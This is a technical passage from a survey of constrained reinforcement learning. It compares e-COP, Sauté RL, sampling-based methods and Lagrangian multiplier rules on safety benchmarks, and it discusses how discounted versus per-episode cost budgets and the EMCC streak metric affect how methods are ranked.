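e-COP's theorem guarantees that the penalised problem and the original constrained problem have the same solutions if β and λ are above certain thresholds, which are unknown in practice. The theorem also assumes that the states the new policy will visit are known, whereas the working version uses the old policy's states and clipping. The guarantee does not cover the intermediate policies, and unlike CPO and ACPO, e-COP has no worst-case limit on how far one update can exceed the budget.

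### e-COP's experiments

Agnihotri and colleagues trained e-COP and seven other methods for 500 episodes of 200 steps, with five runs each. They tried to give the other methods their best discount factors, which ranged from 0.99 to 0.995. The table shows the reward and episode cost for five methods on the seven tasks with a single limit. FOCOPS is a simpler method related to CPO, and P3O uses a penalty instead of a trust region.

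| Task | Limit | e-COP | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid (speed limit) | 20 | 1,653 / 17.3 | 1,431 / 18.8 | 1,465 / 18.5 | 1,669 / 20.1 | 1,734 / 19.7 |
| Point-Circle | 10 | 110.5 / 9.8 | 57.2 / 9.8 | 65.3 / 9.5 | 89.1 / 9.9 | 81.6 / 10.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 10 | 198.6 / 9.8 | 134.4 / 9.6 | 127.1 / 10.1 | 182.6 / 9.8 | 161.9 / 9.9 |
| Point-Reach | 25 | 81.5 / 24.5 | 46.1 / 25.1 | 89.2 / 33.3 | 76.3 / 26.3 | 65.1 / 24.8 |
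| Ant-Reach | 25 | 70.8 / 24.2 | 54.2 / 21.9 | 102.3 / 35.1 | 73.6 / 24.8 | 48.3 / 25.1 |
| Grid (traffic lights) | 75 | 258.1 / 71.3 | 276.3 / 71.8 | 178.1 / 69.3 | 201.5 / 79.3 | 215.4 / 76.6 |
| Bottleneck (traffic) | 50 | 345.1 / 49.7 | 298.3 / 41.4 | 388.1 / 54.3 | 291.1 / 45.3 | 251.3 / 46.6 |

e-COP met every limit on average. Of all the methods that did so on a given task, it earned the most reward on four of the seven. FOCOPS did better on Humanoid, P3O on Ant-Reach and PPO-Lagrangian on Grid. In an eighth task, where a robot had separate limits for hazards and pillars, e-COP again earned the most. Its pillar cost there was 23.7, below the limit of 25 in the results table but above the 20 that the appendix gives for the same limit. Some of the margins are also small compared with the uncertainty. In Point-Reach, e-COP's cost has a 95% confidence interval of ±6.1, so the average of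 24.5 is not clearly below 25.

The comparison is weak evidence about discounted budgets, because the other methods evidently constrained undiscounted cost too. With 200 steps and γ = 0.99, a discounted limit of 25 would allow about 58 evenly spread violations. PPO-Lagrangian ended at 25.1 and 21.9 in the two Reach tasks, and even CPO, which exceeded the limit by 33% and 40%, stayed far below 58. e-COP differs from the other methods in its critic's discount, its penalty and its policy update.

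Changing only the penalty has a noticeable effect on e-COP's reward. Letting β adapt instead of holding it at 5 raised the reward from 150.5 to 168.6 (12%) in Point-Circle with a limit of 20, and from 48.2 to 58.6 (22%) in Ant-Reach. These gains are as large as some of e-COP's leads over other methods. A version of e-COP with a discounted critic would show how much the criterion contributes, but the paper does not test one.

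### Adding the remaining budget to the state

e-COP's policy can depend on the time but not on how much cost the robot has already incurred. For a limit on *expected* cost, that is enough. Two robots in the same place at step 900 have the same future whether they have had 2 violations or 20, and only the average over many episodes counts.

A limit on every single run requires more. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. It starts at $z_0=d$, and each step subtracts the cost just incurred:

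$$z_{t+1}=z_t-c_t.$$

Once z falls below zero, the agent receives a large penalty in place of its usual reward. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard methods can solve without a multiplier. SaFormer's cost-to-go is the same quantity as z in an offline setting.

Sauté's requirement is stricter than a CMDP's. A policy with no violations in half its episodes and 50 in the other half has an expected cost of 25, which meets the usual budget, but it breaks Sauté's limit half the time. With a finite penalty and an imperfectly trained network, some runs may still exceed the limit.

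Because the counter records violations exactly, the critic does not have to predict the total over 1,000 steps. A reward critic can keep its discount without changing what the budget means, but a policy trained with it would gain little from saving budget for use several hundred steps later. The critic also needs the time as well as the remaining budget, because five remaining violations are plenty with 50 steps left but may be too few with 900.

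Sauté RL can also use a discounted limit, but then the problem with late violations returns. The counter becomes $z_{t+1}=(z_t-c_t)/\gamma$, so any unused budget grows at every step. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 25, a robot that has no violations for 500 steps has a remaining budget of about 3,800, far more than it could use in the rest of the episode.

### Adding up costs in a learned model

C2IQL (2025) and Lim and Yoo's staggered resets (2026) are two recent ways of working with episode cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a third, SBSRL, which learns a model of how the robot moves and simulates whole episodes in it. The simplest version adds up the simulated costs over T steps without Bellman updates, so it needs no discount to stabilise them.

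The learned model could be wrong, so SBSRL samples models that are all plausible given the data. It accepts a policy only if the policy's episode cost is at most d minus a safety margin in every sampled model. The aim is to stay within the budget in every training episode, not just at the end of training. In two simulated balancing tasks, SBSRL with 30 sampled models stayed within the budget throughout training, while a version that used only the average model did not.

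A second version uses neural networks and a learned cost critic, and the theoretical guarantee does not cover it. The researchers ran it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a budget of 15 per episode. After learning from 25,000 recorded steps, the car trained for 75 more episodes with each of three random seeds. It improved its reward and stayed within the budget, while a version that relied on the average critic had higher costs.

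The safety margin in the theory is proportional to $T^2$, so an episode five times as long needs a margin 25 times as large at the same model accuracy, or a far more accurate model. CPO's bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so a longer horizon has a similar effect in both theories. Smaller margins were enough in the experiments.

### The price of removing the discount

ACPO's theory requires the process to be *ergodic*, meaning that under every policy the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and does not move through them in a fixed cycle. A robot that can fall and never get up breaks this condition, as does a patient who can die. If such a failure ends all further cost, the long-run average cost is zero.

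Resets make every state reachable again. With episodes of exactly 1,000 steps, the average cost per step is the episode cost divided by 1,000, so ACPO's budget matches the benchmark's. But the step number then repeats in a fixed cycle, which violates the other half of the condition. If episodes can end early, the budgets no longer match, because cost per step and episode cost can rank policies differently.

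The main difficulty for e-COP is noise. Under the assumptions of the earlier variance calculation, an undiscounted sum over e-COP's 200 steps has about 4 times the variance of a discounted sum with γ = 0.99. Over 1,000 steps, it has about 20 times the variance. It is therefore unclear whether e-COP's results would carry over to Safety Gym, especially since undiscounted critics usually reduced performance in the 1,000-step PPO experiments of Zhang, Laroche and colleagues.

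Time-dependent policies also need more data, because each episode visits each time step only once. The episode length must be known in advance, since a policy trained for 200 steps does not define an action for step 201. If the time limit exists only for the benchmark's convenience, the agent may learn to take risks just before it, as in the short-cut example, and a robot that keeps working past the limit will face the consequences. Training on a physical robot also requires returning it to the start after every episode, which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists as a practical limitation of its own method.

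## Lagrangian methods across cost limits (2025): whether a ranking carries over

The comparison of e-COP with other methods used a single cost limit for most tasks, as benchmarks in this field usually do. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) tested whether the method that does best at one limit also does best at another. They compared ways of setting the Lagrange multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and found that no method was consistently best, even within a single task.

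### Design of the study

Four of the tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push) use the Point robot. In the other four, a simulated hopper, walker, cheetah or ant has to move forwards as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. Every training run lasted 35 million steps and used OmniSafe's Lagrangian versions of PPO, with ten random seeds per setting.

Spoor and colleagues first estimated how much reward is available at each level of cost. They trained policies with the multiplier λ fixed at one of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, then plotted average reward against average cost over the last 5% of training. The curve approximates the *Pareto frontier*, the set of trade-offs at which reward cannot rise unless cost rises too. Where the curve is steep, a slightly stricter cost limit greatly reduces the achievable reward.

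The shape of the curve varies between tasks. In Point Circle, it is steep below a cost of about 20 and fairly flat above that. In Point Button, it is close to a straight line. In the hopper task, it is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to 300, and steep again above 300. Slopes are hard to compare between tasks because they depend on the units of reward.

The study then compared three ways of choosing λ. One keeps λ fixed at the value where the estimated cost curve crosses the limit. Another is the gradient-ascent rule of PPO-Lagrangian, which changes λ in proportion to the latest excess over the budget. The third is a PID rule, borrowed from control engineering:

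$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\bigr).$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the measured cost minus the budget, $I_k$ is the running sum of these differences (never below zero), and $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. Gradient ascent adjusts λ using only the accumulated excess, so λ can stay high after cost has fallen and make the policy overcorrect. The other two terms adjust λ for the present cost and its trend. Spoor and colleagues set $K_P$ and $K_I$ to 0.0001 and $K_D$ to 0, so their version did not use the trend.

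The limits were 10 and 25 for the Point tasks and 25 and 400 for the speed-limit tasks. The paper defines its constraint on discounted cost and uses γ = 0.99, but these limits must apply to undiscounted episode cost. With a cost of at most 1 per step, discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so no policy could break a discounted limit of 400. The plotted costs also exceed this bound of 100, reaching about 1,000.

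### The best rule changes with the limit

The table shows average reward, then average cost, for two of the tasks:

| Task and limit | Fixed λ | Gradient ascent | PID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Point Circle, 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Point Circle, 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 / 428.9 | 1,683 / 357.8 | 1,713 / 347.5 |

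In Point Circle, all three methods met both limits. The fixed multiplier earned the most reward at a limit of 10, and PID earned the most at 25. Gradient ascent fell from second place to last. In the hopper task, the best method was gradient ascent within the limit of 25 and PID within the limit of 400.

Some of these leads are small compared with the variation between seeds. In Point Circle, gradient ascent led PID by 1.1 at the lower limit, where both had standard deviations of about 5. In the hopper task at a limit of 400, PID led by 31, with standard deviations of 141 and 160. With ten seeds, differences of this size could easily arise by chance. The ranking of the averages changes with the limit, but the study is weaker evidence that the true ranking also changes.

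PID might also have done better at strict limits with a larger $K_I$. In Point Goal with a limit of 10, PID ended with a cost of 27.5 and gradient ascent with 9.1. Spoor and colleagues estimate that this limit requires a λ of 4.67. Starting from 1, with $K_I$ = 0.0001 and 1,750 updates, PID could reach that value only if the policy exceeded the limit by an average of about 21 violations throughout training. The learning rate for gradient ascent was 350 times as large as $K_I$. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID configuration.

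On the hopper, gradient ascent earned the same average reward at both limits, although its cost rose from about 25 to 358. An experiment with only the limit of 400 would not have revealed that the extra 333 violations per episode earned no additional reward. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits on both steep and flat parts of its curve, such as 20 and 150 for Point Circle and 5, 200 and 400 for the hopper.

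The same advice applies to newer multiplier rules. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats the gradient and PID rules as its special cases. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes λ respond smoothly to cost near the limit instead of switching on abruptly once the policy exceeds the limit.

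### How a change of criterion can reverse a ranking

Spoor and colleagues varied the limit but not the criterion. We can infer from their results that changing the criterion could also change the ranking, because the criterion determines how many violations a given limit allows, so changing it has much the same effect as changing the limit. In the hopper task, an undiscounted limit of 25 per episode is at the edge of the steep part of the curve. The same limit on discounted cost would allow about 250 evenly spread violations, as in the worked case, and 250 is well into the flatter part.

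Consider two invented algorithms, X and Y. X is good at finding safe routes, and Y is better at using a generous allowance of violations. Both use up whatever budget they have, with evenly spread violations:

| Constraint in training | Violations per episode | Reward of X | Reward of Y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Episode cost at most 25 | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| Discounted cost at most 25 | 250 | 18 | 22 |
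| Discounted cost at most 2.5 | 25 | 15 | 12 |

X is better under the episode budget, and Y is better under the discounted budget of the same size. An experimenter who compared them only under the discounted budget would recommend Y, which is the wrong choice for a user who can accept 25 violations per episode. Scoring the policies from that experiment by episode cost would not identify the better algorithm for this user, because both policies would be far over budget and the experimenter still would not know how well either algorithm performs when limited to 25 violations. Any policy that meets the episode budget also meets the discounted budget, but the user cannot infer from this which algorithm earns more reward.

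The converted budget of 2.5 restores the correct ranking, but only because the violations are evenly spread. If Y learned to delay its violations, it might rank higher again.

Curves from fixed multipliers partly avoid this problem because training with a fixed λ does not use a budget. Experimenters who save the cost of each step in their test runs can plot the same policies against either discounted or episode cost.

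### Equal totals, different streaks

Two policies with the same total cost can also differ in how dangerous they are. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with two runs near a forbidden area. The runs have similar total costs, but one has 8 unsafe steps in a row and the other never has more than 3. Eckel et al. argue that a long violation does more harm than a few occasional ones, and that the agent learns more about where the boundary lies from brief crossings.

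They propose a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), which describes behaviour during training. For each run, it takes the longest streak of unsafe steps and divides it by the length of the run. It then keeps the largest of these fractions in each batch of runs and averages over batches:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{m_\tau}{T_\tau}\right],$$

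where D is a batch, $m_\tau$ is the longest streak in run τ and $T_\tau$ is the run's length. A streak of 8 steps in a 50-step run counts as 0.16. In the experiments, Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and average only the highest tenth of the batch values, to focus on the worst behaviour.

The experiments covered five algorithms, with three seeds each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a small task built for the study. In Circle2D, the agent has up to 50 steps to get as close as possible to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it, and the cost limit is 5. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate over training, 0.11 per step. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which correspond to streaks of 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a 50-step run.

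The finished policies ranked in the opposite order. In tests after training, WCSAC had an average cost of 0.01 and CPO had 8.28, well over the limit. EMCC therefore measures how dangerous training was and does not predict how safe the final policy is.

An unsafe policy can also have a low EMCC. On the second-hardest level, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training, 0.18, because it took a short path through the forbidden area. Its final cost was 9, and a single streak of 9 steps in a 50-step run gives an EMCC of exactly 0.18.

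Batch size complicates comparisons between algorithms. In Circle2D, CPO collected ten runs per batch and WCSAC only one. The longest streak in ten runs is usually longer than the longest in a single run, so the comparison probably understates CPO's advantage. In Point Circle, TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of 0.58 in the last third of training and SAC-Lagrangian had 0.21, even though TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was about half as high. Batch size may exaggerate this difference, because TRPO-Lagrangian's batches contained 20 runs and SAC-Lagrangian's only one.

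Dividing by run length prevents a robot from looking safe just because it fell early and stopped incurring cost. It also makes 15 unsafe steps in a 20-step run count the same as 750 in a 1,000-step run.

Unlike discounted cost, EMCC does not depend on when a streak occurs. A 20-step streak in a 1,000-step run counts as 0.02 whether it comes first or last.

Other researchers look at what else a single average leaves out. *SHAPO* (2026) plots the distribution of episode costs, which shows rare episodes with very high costs. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that one total combines the risk from all states and so cannot guarantee safety in any particular state. It uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state.

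### Plotting expected cost by time step

To show when violations happen, experimenters could average the cost at each time step over many test runs and plot the result. The area under this curve is the episode cost. Multiplying each point by $\gamma^t$ before adding them up gives the discounted cost, for any γ the reader chooses. The three policies below have the same episode cost but very different curves:

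| Expected cost per step | Episode cost | Discounted cost, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.025 throughout | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 for the first 50 steps, then 0 | 25 | 19.7 |
| 0 until the last 50 steps, then 0.5 | 25 | 0.001 |

With this plot, a reader could check whether a converted budget was reasonable and whether a ranking depends on the choice of γ.

The plot would not show whether violations come in streaks. A flat line at 0.025 could mean that every run has 25 isolated violations, or that one run in 40 is unsafe on all 1,000 steps and the others have no violations. A measure of streaks or a distribution of episode costs would distinguish these cases.

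Individual points would also be noisy. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark designed for fast simulation, averages its scores over 128 test episodes. With that many episodes and a 2.5% chance of a violation at a given step, the standard error at that step is about 1.4 percentage points, more than half the violation rate. Averaging over blocks of 50 steps would reduce the noise and still leave 20 points in a 1,000-step episode. If runs can end early, the plot should also show how many are still running at each step.

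### What four recent papers disclose

Without such a plot, a reader needs at least four pieces of information to interpret a published cost: the criterion in the stated problem, the discount factor for cost, the budget, and the criterion used for the reported score. The table lists them for four papers from 2025 and 2026. The sample is small and not random, so it cannot show how common each practice is.

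| Paper | Stated constraint | Discount factor for cost | Budget | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues | Discounted cost | 0.99 | 10 and 25, or 25 and 400 | "Cost", with no criterion named |
| *SB-TRPO* | Discounted cost of zero | 0.99 | 0 | Total episode cost and share of episodes without violations |
| Tangri and Calliess | Probability that discounted cost exceeds a limit | 1 in the experiments | 150, 100 or 5.5, exceeded in at most 2% of episodes | Share of episodes over the limit |
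| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Episode cost | None in the constraint, not given for the learned critic | 6, 1.5 or 15 | Accumulated episode cost |

Two of the four papers, *SB-TRPO* and the one by Tangri and Calliess, state all four items. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* does so for its simpler version but gives no discount factor for the cost critic in its neural-network version. Spoor and colleagues leave out only the criterion of the reported cost, which a reader can work out from the size of the numbers. If the limit had been 25 and the costs below 100, a reader could not have worked it out from the numbers alone.

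A paper can disclose its criteria fully and still use different ones in its theory and experiments. Tangri and Calliess define their constraint with a discount factor below 1, but set the factor to exactly 1 in the experiments. This makes their scores easy to interpret, but their worst-case bound no longer limits the violation. The stated and reported criteria also differ in *SB-TRPO*, which is harmless at a budget of zero.

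A paper can state its criterion briefly. *CRAX* says in one sentence that the reported cost is undiscounted and that a policy counts as safe if its cost is below 25. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives a formula for the sum of costs that its multiplier rule compares with the budget, and the formula contains no discount factor.
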